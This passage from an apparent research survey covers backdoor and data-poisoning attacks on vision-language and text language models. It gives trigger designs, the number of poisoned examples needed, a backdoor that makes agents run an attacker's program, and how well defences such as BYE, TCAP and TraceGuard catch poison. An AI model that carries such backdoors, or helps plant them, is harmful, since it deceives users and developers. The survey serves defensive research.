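Some attacks use a text trigger and an image trigger together, which should make accidental activation less likely. *BackdoorVLM* trained models on examples containing both triggers, then tested each trigger alone. With VL-Trojan's combined trigger, LLaVA-1.5 refused 100% of the time when given only the text trigger and never when given only the image trigger. Other combined triggers gave similar results, although the image trigger contributed somewhat more when the attack aimed to make the model name another concept.

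If every poisoned example contains both halves of the trigger, the text and the patch, responding to the text alone brings the loss close to its minimum. The gradient is then small, as it is for any example the model already predicts well, so further training teaches the model little about the patch.

The researchers therefore added examples that contained only one half of the trigger and had normal responses. This changed VL-Trojan's refusal results on LLaVA-1.5 considerably:

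| Training data | Text half only | Image half only | Both halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both halves in every poisoned example | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| With added single-half examples | 9.3% | 0% | 98.8% |

The model can thus learn to require both halves of the trigger if the training data force it to, but this did not work equally well in every case. With the benchmark's simplest combined trigger, LLaVA-1.5 still refused 79.1% of the time when only the text half was present.

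These results are consistent with VL-Trojan's 99.94% for its patch alone, because the poisoned examples in that experiment contained no text trigger and the model had to learn the patch. *BackdoorVLM* tested VL-Trojan only with a text trigger present during training, so its results are weak evidence of how well the fitted patch would work by itself on newer models.

### Which parts have to change?

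*BackdoorVLM* also varied which parts of LLaVA-1.5 the training could change. These tests used the small patch at a poisoning rate of 5%:

| Trainable parts | Refusal | Another concept | Target picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder only | 99.8% | 41.4% | 85.6% |
| Language model only | 99.6% | 64.0% | 45.7% |
| Language model and connector | 99.3% | 64.8% | 59.5% |
| All three parts | 99.9% | 77.1% | 98.4% |
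| Language model and connector, through LoRA | 99.5% | 82.3% | 93.6% |

A model can learn to refuse when an image contains a patch, whichever part of the model is trained. Teaching it to describe an entirely different picture is harder, and training the encoder as well raised success from 59.5% to 98.4%. However, LoRA reached 93.6% with the encoder still frozen, so freezing cannot fully explain the lower figure. Differences in training settings may also have contributed. Training the encoder at a poisoning rate of 1%, where the patch failed, would test VL-Trojan's explanation more directly, but the benchmark compared frozen and trained encoders only at 5%.

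Freezing almost all of a model's parameters may offer some protection. Liang and colleagues repeated eight attacks on a version of LLaVA with only about 3 million trainable parameters, compared with about 1 billion in OpenFlamingo, and none succeeded more than 3.2% of the time. They suggest limiting the number of trainable parameters as a defence. But they changed the model as well as the number of trainable parameters, so either could explain the low success rates.

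The LoRA results above also show that a backdoor can fit into a small set of added weights. TrojVLM planted one by training only a connector, although its attackers controlled the training and used far more poisoned data. Developers therefore cannot assume that a model is safe because they froze most of it.

### Several triggers in one model

An attacker who wants different responses on different occasions may need more than one backdoor. In *MTAttack* (2026), Wang, Pang and colleagues planted up to four image triggers in one model, each with its own response. The attacker needs a copy of the vision encoder but has no control over the training.

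Triggers made with older methods interfered with one another. When the researchers used VL-Trojan's method to make four triggers for Qwen2.5-VL, the model gave the right response 40.8% of the time and a response meant for another trigger 46.2% of the time. VL-Trojan separates triggered pictures from clean ones but has no mechanism for separating pictures with different triggers.

MTAttack optimizes all the triggers jointly so that each shifts images into its own region of the encoder's feature space, away from clean images and from images with other triggers. With four triggers, the model gave the attacker's intended response 95.6 to 99.4% of the time across three models and two photo datasets.

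Wang and colleagues also found that the triggered features do not need to resemble those of whatever the attacker wants the model to describe. A trigger can move pictures to any unused region of the feature space, and instruction tuning then links that region to the attacker's response. The same triggers worked when the researchers changed the responses from descriptions of people to road signs or website links. This supports VL-Trojan's basic idea that a trigger's most important property is being distinct.

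The comparison with VL-Trojan is less reliable than these high rates suggest. With a single trigger on Qwen2.5-VL, VL-Trojan succeeded 99.5% of the time on COCO but only 4% on Flickr30K, even though the two are similar collections of everyday photographs. This gap suggests that its results depend heavily on details of the set-up.

### Choosing the response after training

MTAttack's responses are fixed once the model is trained. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled*, removed this limit for image captions. Their poisoned examples teach the model a general rule instead of a few fixed pairs of triggers and responses. Each poisoned picture contains inserted content that varies between examples, and the caption describes that content instead of the main picture. After training, the attacker can insert something new, and the model will describe it.

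Visible content would be easy to notice, so the attacker instead uses a public vision encoder to compute faint noise that gives a picture nearly the same features as the visible content would. Freezing the encoder helps the attacker because the encoder then responds to the noise the same way before and after instruction tuning.

Lin and colleagues tuned LLaVA-1.6 with its encoder frozen, starting from 3,500 clean image-caption pairs. On captions not used in the poisoning, the attack succeeded 92% of the time with visible content and 86% with faint noise. MTAttack and a version of TrojVLM with several triggers scored 0% on such captions, as expected, since they teach only the pairs in their training data. An attack adapted from the task of locating objects in pictures did better than these two, reaching 37 to 50%.

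The result for faint noise is more convincing. An unpoisoned model already described the visible content 43.3% of the time, but it produced the attacker's caption only 1.7% of the time when given the noise, so nearly all of the 86% comes from the backdoor.

Lin and colleagues counted an answer as a success if it scored at least 0.6 for similarity in meaning to the target, so the model did not have to repeat the attacker's caption word for word. When a model received only the content to be inserted, with no other picture around it, about 90% of its captions passed. That is about the highest rate one could expect from the attack, which came close to it.

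The same noise also succeeded about 78% of the time on Qwen3-VL. When the researchers halved the permitted change to 8 steps per colour value, the limit that Shadowcast used, the rate fell to about 61%. In a test on LLaVA-1.6, they made the noise from pictures that an image generator had drawn for 200 written captions. This succeeded 83.7% of the time at the higher noise limit, so an attacker would not need a suitable photograph. All of these tests involved captioning, and it remains unclear whether an attacker could also control answers to specific questions.

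## How many poisoned examples are needed, and does clean data undo them?

Shadowcast needed only 50 poisoned examples among 3,500 clean ones (1.4%). In LLaVA-1.5's mixture of about 665,000 examples, 50 would be less than 0.01%. That would still be enough if success depends on the number of poisoned examples, but if it depends on their share, the attacker would need about 9,500. One person could prepare 50 examples fairly quickly and might well get them past a reviewer, whereas 9,500 would take far more work and be easier to notice.

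Most experiments on vision-language models cannot show whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data, because researchers usually keep the clean data fixed and add more poison, which raises both. In *Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation*, Zhong, Sun and colleagues (2025) used a mismatch between the picture and the question as the trigger. They tuned models on 5,000 clean visual questions plus poisoned ones. One version of the attack succeeded on 89 to 96% of test items with 50 poisoned examples, and on more than 99% with 250. An item counted as a success if any of several mismatches set off the backdoor, so a single attempt would succeed less often. Zhong and colleagues also report that the attack stayed effective with fine-tuning sets of different sizes. If only the clean data grew, this would suggest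 that number matters more than share.

A few poisoned examples may not be enough to plant a backdoor, even in a small dataset. In *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tuned LLaVA-1.5 on 3,000 examples, and the backdoor failed when only three (0.1%) were poisoned.

The number of poisoned examples may matter more than their share of the training data. A small patch failed in *BackdoorVLM* with about 200 poisoned examples in 20,000 (1%), while a standard patch mostly worked in the MABA experiments with about 700 in 350,000 (0.2%). This comparison is only a hint, because the two set-ups differ in many other ways.

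### Why extra clean data might not matter

The way training works gives some reason to expect that number matters. Each training step, of size η, goes against the average gradient of a batch of B examples. In one pass through the data, N poisoned examples with gradients g₁ to g_N therefore move the weights by

−(η/B) · (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N)

This expression does not depend on the size of the dataset. Adding clean examples makes the pass longer but does not reduce the total change that the poisoned examples make to the weights, so clean examples weaken the attack only if their own updates counteract that change. This is a simplification, because each gradient depends on the current weights and most training programs also rescale the steps.

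How much the clean examples weaken the attack should depend on what they contain. Suppose an attacker adds 50 examples meant to make a model misidentify hamburgers, and one clean example in 100 names a hamburger correctly. The table compares this attack with a backdoor whose trigger never appears in the clean data.

| | 3,500 clean examples | 665,000 clean examples |
|---|---|---|
| Clean examples that name a hamburger correctly | 35 | 6,650 |
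| Poisoned share of all examples with hamburger-like features | 59% | 0.7% |
| Poisoned share of all examples with the trigger | 100% | 100% |

By this reasoning, a backdoor could survive heavy dilution with clean data, while trigger-free poisoning would need more poisoned examples as the number of clean examples of the same concept grows. A false claim that hamburgers are healthy might survive better than a wrong name for them, since most captions of hamburgers don't mention health and so don't contradict the claim.

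### Evidence from text models

The best evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data comes from text-only language models. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) reported what was then the largest experiment of this kind. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They gave larger models more text, as developers normally do, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents that trained the models to write gibberish after a trigger.

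One hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size. Those 250 made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which had more than 20 times as much clean text. The attack did not become much weaker as the models and their datasets grew, which suggests that its success did not depend on the share of poisoned text.

Pretraining on plain text is a long way from visual instruction tuning. A second set of experiments is closer, because Souly and colleagues poisoned the instruction tuning of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a text model from Meta. The poison taught it to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed. The researchers fitted a formula to the results:

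success rate ≈ 0.86 · D^(−r), where r = 0.86^N

Here D is the size of the dataset and N is the number of poisoned examples. Solving the equation for a success rate of 80% gives about 31 poisoned examples in a dataset of 3,500 and about 35 in one of 665,000, which is 190 times as large.

The larger figure comes from extending the formula well beyond the 100,000 examples the researchers tested, and they warn that small changes in the data can produce a different equation. The formula also describes only one text backdoor, so it can't be used to estimate how many pictures an attacker would need.

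For visual instruction tuning, the result suggests that merging a poisoned dataset into a much larger one may not make a backdoor harmless. This has not been tested for an image trigger that has to pass through a frozen encoder. Whether the result applies to Shadowcast is even less certain. The clean data added in the Llama experiment consisted of harmless instructions, which do not contradict the poisoned answers to harmful requests, but LLaVA-1.5's mixture may contain many correct answers about whatever the attacker wants to misrepresent.

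A direct test would keep the number of poisoned examples at 50 while increasing the number of clean examples in steps from 3,500 to 665,000. It would need one version with a trigger and two without, one that keeps the clean examples about the attacked concept and one that removes them. It would also need runs with more poisoned examples, perhaps 200 and 1,000, in case 50 are too few for the image trigger to work even in the smallest dataset.

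### Why the number is not a universal constant

Even if the amount of clean data matters little, other training choices, such as the learning rate, can greatly change how many poisoned examples an attack needs. When Souly and colleagues taught GPT-3.5-turbo to switch to German after a trigger, they needed 20 poisoned examples to exceed an 80% success rate at the highest learning rate they tried, and 90 at a rate one-sixteenth as high. At a lower learning rate, each example changes the weights less. An attacker who contributes to a public dataset usually cannot know which rate a developer will choose.

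The training method may matter as well. *PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) tested trigger-free poisoning on 12 text models, adding ten poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones. The poison was meant to make the models mention a chosen place, name, animal or year whenever they did a particular writing task. In its most favourable version, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time on 11 of the 12 models.

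The average success rate was 43.1% with LoRA but 4.7% when training changed all the weights. Sun and colleagues think full training dilutes the poison's signal across many more weights. But they used a learning rate ten times as high for LoRA, which could explain much of the gap. Running both methods at several learning rates would separate the two explanations. The same test on LLaVA-1.5 would be useful because many people adapt open models with LoRA.

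*PoisonForge* also shows that a few poisoned examples can be enough without a trigger, at least when the clean data do not contradict them. None of the clean examples came from the targeted writing task. Sun and colleagues mostly kept the poisoning rate at 1%, so their results do not show how adding clean data would affect the attack.

### Damage to ordinary answers

The share of poison may still decide how much a model's general quality suffers. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied this in language models. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model finds text harder to predict, and compared poisoned models with clean ones on clean text. If ε is the poisoning rate, the relative increase in perplexity was roughly

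Δ ≈ C · ε^a

where C and a depend on the model and on how long it has trained.

By a simple argument, the exponent a should be 2. The loss is almost flat near the best weights for clean data. Poison moves the weights by a distance proportional to ε, and the loss rises with the square of that distance. But Halder and colleagues measured exponents that were not whole numbers, so they looked for conditions under which this argument fails.

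They found such conditions in a simplified linear model in which a few extreme examples carry much of the information. Limiting the influence of extreme examples removes some of the poison but also some of the useful signal, and the best compromise depends on the poisoning rate. If q describes how quickly extreme examples become rare, the damage scales as the poisoning rate to the power q/(q + 2) when the model's size grows in proportion to the data, and to the power 2 − 2/q when data are plentiful for its size. For q = 3, these exponents are 0.6 and about 1.33, so a tenfold cut in the poisoning rate would reduce the damage by a factor of about 4 in the first case and 22 in the second, compared with 100 under the simple argument.

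The theory is compatible with the finding of Souly and colleagues, because Halder and colleagues did not measure whether a backdoor works. Mixing 50 poisoned examples into 665,000 clean ones could make any loss of general quality too small to notice while leaving the backdoor intact.

Applying the theory to visual instruction tuning involves two untested steps. Halder and colleagues offer its link to real language models only as a hypothesis, and their experiments used pretraining on text, with more poison than a typical attack. Researchers could test whether the theory applies by replacing the answers in different shares of the LLaVA-1.5 mixture with random wrong ones, training models of several sizes on the result, and measuring their loss on clean visual questions.

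### When clean examples strengthen the poison

Clean data can even help an attack. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a text model to answer only in German, then had it write lists of numbers. The lists contained no German words, and every request for a list included the same first name. A fresh copy of the model, Qwen3-8B, never answered in German after training on 5,000 of these lists. When the researchers added to the training data 100,000 lists written without the German instruction, in response to requests without that name, the trained model answered 72% of ordinary questions in German if the name appeared. It always answered in English when the question included a different name or none.

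The model still did not answer in German after training on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps as in the largest mixture, so more training steps do not explain the change.

Three other experiments had similar results. In one, training on old-fashioned bird names led a model to write like someone from the 19th century. In another, training on examples of cheating on tests, with prompts that asked for the cheating, made a model give more harmful answers to unrelated questions. The third trained a small image classifier on handwritten digits, with a white patch as the trigger. The table gives the rate of the unwanted behaviour with the trigger present.

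| Experiment | Poison without added clean data | With closely matching clean data | With other clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| German answers | 0% | Up to 72.0% | 0% with general instructions |
| 19th-century style | 8.1% | Up to 71.9% | Almost 0% with general instructions |
| Harmful answers | 6.7% | 15.7% | 6.0% with maths problems; 9.7% with general instructions |
| Misread digits | 9.8% | 60.5% | 6.2% with digits of other kinds |

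Clean examples helped most when they matched the poison's task and format but lacked the trigger. General instructions had no effect in the first two experiments and helped slightly in the third. Maths problems did not help. Replacing only half of the matching number lists with general instructions weakened the effect but did not remove it.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a small regression model. In the poisoned data, the task and the trigger always occur together, so training can link the unwanted behaviour to either, and it tends to choose the task. Matching clean examples show the task without the behaviour, which leaves the trigger as the better explanation. The predicted strength of the backdoor is

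L = 1 / [1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)]

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for a perfect match. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task or to the trigger.

With the researchers' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L ≈ 0.03. Adding 100,000 matching clean examples raises L to 0.76, while adding unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03. With only 50 poisoned examples and the same 100,000 matching clean ones, L is about 0.03. The real experiment also had a minimum, since Qwen3-8B began to learn the German backdoor only at about 500 poisoned examples. Clean data could also weaken the effect when there was so much of it that the average batch contained fewer than one poisoned example.

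That last result would apply to 50 poisoned examples in the LLaVA-1.5 mixture, because only about one in 100 batches of 128 examples would contain any poison. Yet the 250 documents in the pretraining experiments worked despite making up an even smaller share of the data. Gibberish after a trigger is probably much easier to learn than a language that never appears in the training examples.

Most visual attacks also show the desired response openly, so the model can often learn it without help from clean data. In the closest comparison, the digit experiment, Clarke and colleagues put the patch on digits from 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. The classifier learned to misread patched 0s to 4s with or without the added clean data. The clean data mattered for patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s, which never appeared with the wrong label in training.

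This suggests that a merged collection could help a trigger spread to new kinds of pictures in a vision-language model, because it supplies many similar examples without the trigger. But the effect is untested in LLaVA-1.5, which has a frozen encoder and a language model that the small digit classifier lacks. An experimenter could put a trigger only on pictures of animals, keep the number of poisoned examples fixed, and add either clean pictures of animals or unrelated examples. Testing the trigger on pictures of vehicles would then show whether the clean animal pictures had broadened the backdoor.

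The same explanation gives no reason to expect clean data to help trigger-free poisoning. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from all their number-list examples, the German answers disappeared in all nine versions they tried.

### Does later clean training remove the poison?

Clean data can have a different effect when it comes after the poisoned data than when the two are mixed. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the start of Llama's instruction tuning, further training on clean examples eventually reduced the attack success rate almost to zero. In their pretraining experiments, continued training on clean text also weakened a backdoor, but slowly. A developer's usual training may therefore not continue long enough to remove one.

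Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found a backdoor that survived clean instruction tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. They trained three text models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned, before this clean training turned them into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor made an agent write a command that would download and run an attacker's program.

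For the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, the headline success rate is 92.7%. Hu and colleagues ran each test prompt 32 times and counted it as a success if at least one answer contained the malicious command. This is a reasonable measure of the danger when an attacker gets many chances, but it is much higher than the chance of success in one attempt. An agent that wrote the command only 8% of the time on every prompt would score

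1 − (1 − 0.08)³² ≈ 93%

The actual rate per attempt was still high, at 50.9%. Both figures are for a trigger that can occur naturally, a file path containing a certain company's name. With a rare string of characters as the trigger, the agent wrote the command at least once for 10.5% of prompts and in 1.8% of single attempts. These successes must have been concentrated on a small set of prompts, because an even spread would have produced at least one success for more than a third of all prompts.

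The form of the poison also mattered. The successful documents stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software update. When the poisoned documents showed conversations in which an assistant followed the rule, the more effective trigger worked on only 3.2% of prompts after all the clean training. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean conversations easily overwrite a learned pattern of response but leave a learned "fact" intact.

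This experiment also shows that the number of poisoned documents needed can vary widely between behaviours. The 0.1% rate corresponds to about 500,000 poisoned documents. With 2,500 documents and the rare trigger, the agent wrote the command at least once for only 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to produce gibberish, but their models did not have to reproduce an exact command after several more stages of training.

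A model built by visual instruction tuning could therefore inherit a backdoor from the web text used to pretrain its language model. The amount of later training gives little reason to expect that the backdoor would be removed. Hu and colleagues' instruction tuning alone made five passes through about 144,000 examples, or about 720,000 in total, which is roughly as many as one pass through the LLaVA-1.5 mixture.

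That experiment did not include images, however, so it is an inference that the backdoor would survive visual training. To test this, researchers could connect a clean vision encoder to the poisoned 4-billion-parameter model, train the combined model on clean visual instructions, and check the text trigger after each stage, both with and without a picture. A second experiment could poison the visual instructions and follow them with 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 clean ones. Most poisoned visual examples show the model how to respond instead of stating a rule, so they may be easier to overwrite than the prose documents were.

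## Can poisoned examples be caught before or during training?

The easiest check on a downloaded dataset is to compare each file's hash with the one its publisher released. The publisher can also sign the list of hashes with a secret key, which lets anyone use the matching public key to confirm that the holder of the secret key signed the list and that it has not changed since.

These checks detect web images that were replaced after a dataset's release. They cannot detect poison that was in the data on release day, because the publisher computes the hash from the poisoned file and every later copy matches it. The FineVision team could sign its whole collection and still pass on an altered answer from one of the datasets it merged. Hashes are more useful once somebody has found the poison, because a developer who kept the hashes of the training files can tell whether the poisoned version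 went into a model. If the collection also records who contributed each example, its maintainers can remove everything the poisoner's account contributed.

### Checking examples one at a time

Someone has to look at the examples to find poison that was in the dataset from the start. A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each of the 665,000 examples in the LLaVA-1.5 mixture would need about 1,850 hours, or 46 working weeks. The reviewer would also catch only poison that looks wrong, and would miss Shadowcast's pictures of salad because their captions match what the pictures appear to show.

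Developers of large datasets often leave the checking to CLIP. Besides its vision encoder, CLIP has one for text, and the two give a picture and its caption similar lists of numbers. If u is the list for the picture and v the list for the text, their similarity is

s = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

and the filter drops the pairs with the lowest scores. A beach with the caption "banana" gets a low score, but a salad with a caption about salad normally gets a high one.

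*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested this filter and two others on a range of attacks. One of the two, VDC, uses a vision-language model to look for contradictions between a picture and its text, and the other looks for outliers in CLIP's feature space. The attacks included MP-Nav, which strengthens trigger-free poisoning like Shadowcast's by choosing the concepts and pictures more carefully. The table shows the share of poisoned examples each filter removed.

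| Attack | Does the text contradict the picture? | CLIP similarity | VDC | Outlier filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VL-Trojan | Yes | 96.6% | 86.2% | 8.6% |
| Zhong and colleagues' mismatch attack | In some details | 13.2% | 32.4% | 3.6% |
| CBV | No | 7.6% | 8.0% | 12.8% |
| Shadowcast | No | 0% | 14.0% | 50.0% |
| MP-Nav | No | 0% | 0% | 10.0% |

The similarity filter also removed about 5% of the clean examples in each case, so discarding 5% of the data at random would have caught more of the Shadowcast poison. VDC did worse than chance on Shadowcast too, removing 23% of the clean examples but only 14% of the poisoned ones. Both filters are still worth running, because they find nearly all of the VL-Trojan poison, whose responses are unrelated to the pictures.

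The zero for Shadowcast is a little surprising, because a filter with the same vision encoder as the target should receive hamburger-like features next to a text about salad. Li and colleagues separately found that Shadowcast's poisoned pairs did score somewhat lower than typical clean ones, but hardly any scored low enough to stand out. Their filter used a small version of CLIP. If the attack targeted a different encoder, the pixel changes would have affected the filter less, and the pairs would have scored like normal ones. Running the filter with the encoder of the model in training might catch more, and testing this would take little compute.

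### BYE: where does the model's attention go?

A developer can also train on the suspect data and study the effect on the model. *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach in a filter called BYE. When a language model computes its next token, each layer gives every earlier token a weight, called attention, which controls how much information the layer takes from that token. Rong and colleagues found that when a picture contains the trigger, a backdoored model's attention to the picture tends to concentrate on the trigger.

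They measure this with entropy. Let a₁ to a₅₇₆ be the attention that one layer gives to LLaVA-1.5's 576 image tokens as the model starts its answer. The entropy is

H = −(a₁ log a₁ + a₂ log a₂ + … + a₅₇₆ log a₅₇₆)

If the weights sum to 1 and are all equal, H is log 576, or about 6.36. If four squares share all of the attention equally, H is log 4, or about 1.39. Low entropy is therefore a sign of a possible trigger. BYE has three stages:

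1. Tune the model on the whole dataset, poison included. Then run it on the same examples and record the attention in every layer.
2. Compute the entropies and fit two bell curves to each layer's values. Keep only the layers in which the curves are clearly apart, meaning that |μ₁ − μ₂| / √(σ₁² + σ₂²) is at least 2, where μ is a curve's mean and σ its standard deviation.
3. Average each example's entropy over those layers and fit two bell curves again. Discard the examples that belong to the lower curve, and tune the model again on the rest.

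The developer needs no clean reference data and no knowledge of the trigger, but has to pay for training twice.

In the main tests, 10% of the training examples had a small patch in the picture and the same fixed response. BYE reduced the attack success rate on LLaVA-1.5 from 83–100% to at most 1.4% on four datasets. On InternVL2.5, a newer open model, the rate fell from 77–100% to 7–12%. Normal performance rose or fell by less than three points.

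A weak trigger probably helped BYE stop the backdoor. On one captioning dataset, BYE removed only 80% of the 1,000 poisoned examples from LLaVA-1.5's training data. The nearly 200 that remained made up about 2% of the filtered data, yet the backdoor worked only 1.4% of the time after training. The small patch in *BackdoorVLM* also needed a lot of poisoned data. VL-Trojan's fitted patch needed far less, so its backdoor might well still work after four-fifths of the poisoned examples were removed.

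The fixed response also makes the test easier than a real case. A developer could have found the poison without BYE by sorting the training responses by frequency, because the same odd sentence appeared in a tenth of the dataset. BYE uses only attention, so the repetition did not help it directly.

### TCAP: attention to the whole prompt

*TCAP* (Liu, Fang and Cong, 2026) found two situations where BYE fails. A trigger blended over the whole image leaves attention no small area to concentrate on, so entropy may not fall. On LLaVA-NeXT, BYE discarded clean examples and kept the poisoned ones. For two of the five datasets, the retrained model answered every ordinary question wrong and gave the attacker's response to every triggered one.

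BYE also works less well on newer models, even against a patch. On Qwen3-VL it flagged nearly all of the poisoned examples, but only 14.5% of what it flagged was poisoned. These figures imply that it would have thrown away about two-thirds of the dataset. On LLaVA-NeXT it flagged just 7% of the examples poisoned with the patch.

Liu and colleagues instead propose TCAP, which measures how a model divides its attention among three parts of the prompt: the system prompt (fixed instructions and formatting markers), the picture, and the user's question. Each layer of the model contains many attention heads, and each head computes its own set of attention weights. For every head, TCAP adds up the weights in each part of the prompt. For example, a head that normally gives 50% of its attention to the system prompt and 30% to the picture might give 10% to the system prompt and 80% to the picture on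 a triggered example. Liu and colleagues found such shifts in a small number of heads in the later layers, while a few other heads shifted attention from the picture to the system prompt.

To find these heads, TCAP uses only the system prompt's share, since an attacker who alters pictures and questions cannot change that text. It fits between one and five bell curves to the shares in each head of the last eight layers, then separates a rare group of examples from the common one. A head scores higher the less these two groups overlap:

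score = 1 / (overlap + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The ten best heads vote on every example. A statistical method that other researchers developed for human annotators who make mistakes then estimates how reliable each head is and combines the votes.

TCAP reduced the attack success rate to below 7% in 14 of 15 combinations of model and dataset, and to 15.6% in the other, when the trigger was a pattern blended over 10% of the training pictures. It found all the poisoned examples when the trigger was a fixed greeting at the start of the question. After filtering, attacks triggered by a type of sentence structure still succeeded 24% of the time on InternVL2.5, 7% on LLaVA-NeXT and 0% on Qwen3-VL.

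At 5%, the lowest poisoning rate in these experiments, TCAP still found every example poisoned with a patch and 82% of those poisoned with a faint wave pattern. But the result for the wave pattern depends heavily on the settings. With six voting heads instead of ten, TCAP found only 1% of the wave-pattern examples at the usual poisoning rate of 10%. Liu and colleagues could compare settings because they knew which examples they had poisoned. A developer without that knowledge has to rely on the published settings, which may not suit a different model and dataset.

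Both BYE and TCAP depend on poisoned examples forming a recognisable group. That is plausible when they make up a tenth of a dataset with one type of task. But the LLaVA-1.5 mixture contains several types, and its ordinary groups probably differ in attention too, since reading a sign is unlike describing a landscape. Fifty poisoned examples could easily go undetected among these differences. Trigger-free poison is also a problem, because it has no trigger to attract attention.

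### TraceGuard: examples that work together

TraceGuard starts from what any poison has to do during training, with or without a trigger. A few examples can change a large model only if they push its weights in a common direction. For a single layer, the similarity between the gradients g of two examples i and j splits into two factors:

⟨gᵢ, gⱼ⟩ = ⟨hᵢ, hⱼ⟩ · ⟨δᵢ, δⱼ⟩

Here h is the layer's input and δ is the gradient of the loss at the layer's output. Examples that teach the same false lesson should have similar δ, so they reinforce one another most when their h is similar too. An attacker can make each example look normal, but making the examples' gradients point in different directions would weaken the attack.

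Li and colleagues do not compute these gradients, which would require training the model. They look for traces of such cooperation with CLIP's frozen encoders. For each picture, TraceGuard finds the ten most similar pictures in the dataset and checks whether their texts resemble the picture's own text:

support = (1/10) · Σ ⟨tᵢ, tⱼ⟩

where tᵢ is the list of numbers for the example's text and the sum runs over the ten neighbours j. An altered picture of salad may have hamburgers as neighbours, whose captions do not talk about salad, so its support is low. The same calculation in the other direction starts from similar texts and compares their pictures.

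The first of the remaining four features follows one path through picture neighbours and then text neighbours, follows another in the reverse order, and compares where they end. The second measures how much less similar the texts of a group of neighbouring pictures are to each other than the pictures are, or does the same for the pictures of neighbouring texts. The last two measure how common an example's phrases are in the dataset, and how much better its text would fit the texts of neighbouring pictures if one phrase were removed. None of the six features is enough alone. At a setting that flags 5% of clean examples, the path comparison found 90% of the Shadowcast poison but only 16% of the poison from BadCLIP, an attack on CLIP.

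TraceGuard therefore combines the features into five rankings and counts how many of them place each example in the top 10%. It then picks one ranking and decides how much of its top to treat as suspicious. If p is a candidate share of the dataset and c is the average count inside that share minus the average outside it, TraceGuard chooses the p that maximises

p · (c − 2)

For example, if the top 5% of examples have an average count of 3.5 and the rest average 0.34, then c is 3.16 and the score is 0.058. If the top 10% average 2.6 and the rest 0.27, the score is 0.033, so TraceGuard chooses 5%. It then revises the selection by checking for unusual phrases that many of the suspicious examples share, or for a sudden drop in one of the features.

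Li and colleagues tested the method on 19 attack set-ups, nine of which involve tuning a vision-language model. On average, it removed 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones. It found all of the Shadowcast and MP-Nav poison, reducing Shadowcast's success rate from 97.2% to 0.2% and MP-Nav's from 94.3% to 0.7%. Among these defences, this is the strongest published result against trigger-free poisoning. For a dataset of about 592,000 examples, nearly as large as the LLaVA-1.5 mixture, the calculations take three to four hours on H100 graphics processors.

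Accuracy on ordinary tasks fell by 19 points after filtering in the Shadowcast test and by 14 in the MP-Nav test. The loss of clean examples that TraceGuard wrongly discarded was not the main cause. When Li and colleagues removed only the poison from the Shadowcast data, accuracy still fell from 90.2% to 69.5%. The poisoned examples in such attacks truthfully describe their visible subject, so training on them may have improved the model's score on the accuracy test.

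#### Where TraceGuard fails

The choice of encoder matters a great deal. The results above come from one version of CLIP. Li and colleagues repeated the filtering with four other encoders:

| Encoder | Shadowcast poison removed | MP-Nav poison removed | Clean examples removed (Shadowcast / MP-Nav) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (default) | 100% | 100% | 7.4% / 4.5% |
| CLIP RN50 | 2% | 0% | 5.1% / 5.0% |
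| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 3% | 0% | 11.3% / 11.3% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 100% | 100% | 49.9% / 53.3% |
| SigLIP Base | 100% | 0% | 7.4% / 9.7% |

Only the default encoder found both kinds of poison without discarding about half of the clean data. A developer who does not know which examples are poisoned cannot tell which encoder works, so the headline figures for trigger-free poisoning are probably too optimistic for an unfamiliar dataset.

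TraceGuard also removes data when none of it is poisoned. It discarded 5 to 10% of three clean datasets and 20% of a clean mixture. In the mixture, it removed 41% of the examples from CC3M but only 6% of those from one part of COCO. A developer who merges many sources could therefore lose much of a clean source, and should not treat a flagged example as evidence against whoever contributed it.

Even a high detection rate can fail to stop an attack. TraceGuard removed 91% of the poison in ToxicTextCLIP, an attack on CLIP's training, and the attack still succeeded 94% of the time. Removing all of the poison in a follow-up test reduced the attack's success rate to 1.6%. This fits the evidence that the number of poisoned examples can matter more than their share of the training data. If an attacker contributes 700 poisoned examples and a filter catches 90% of them, 70 remain, and Shadowcast needed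 about 50 in its original setting.

The CBV result is weak evidence about the defence because there were almost no successful attacks to prevent. TraceGuard removed 90% of CBV's poisoned examples, but Li and colleagues' version of the attack evidently did not work even without filtering. It succeeded only 4.4% of the time, whereas Guo and colleagues had reported rates above 80% on LLaVA-1.5.

### Changing the training

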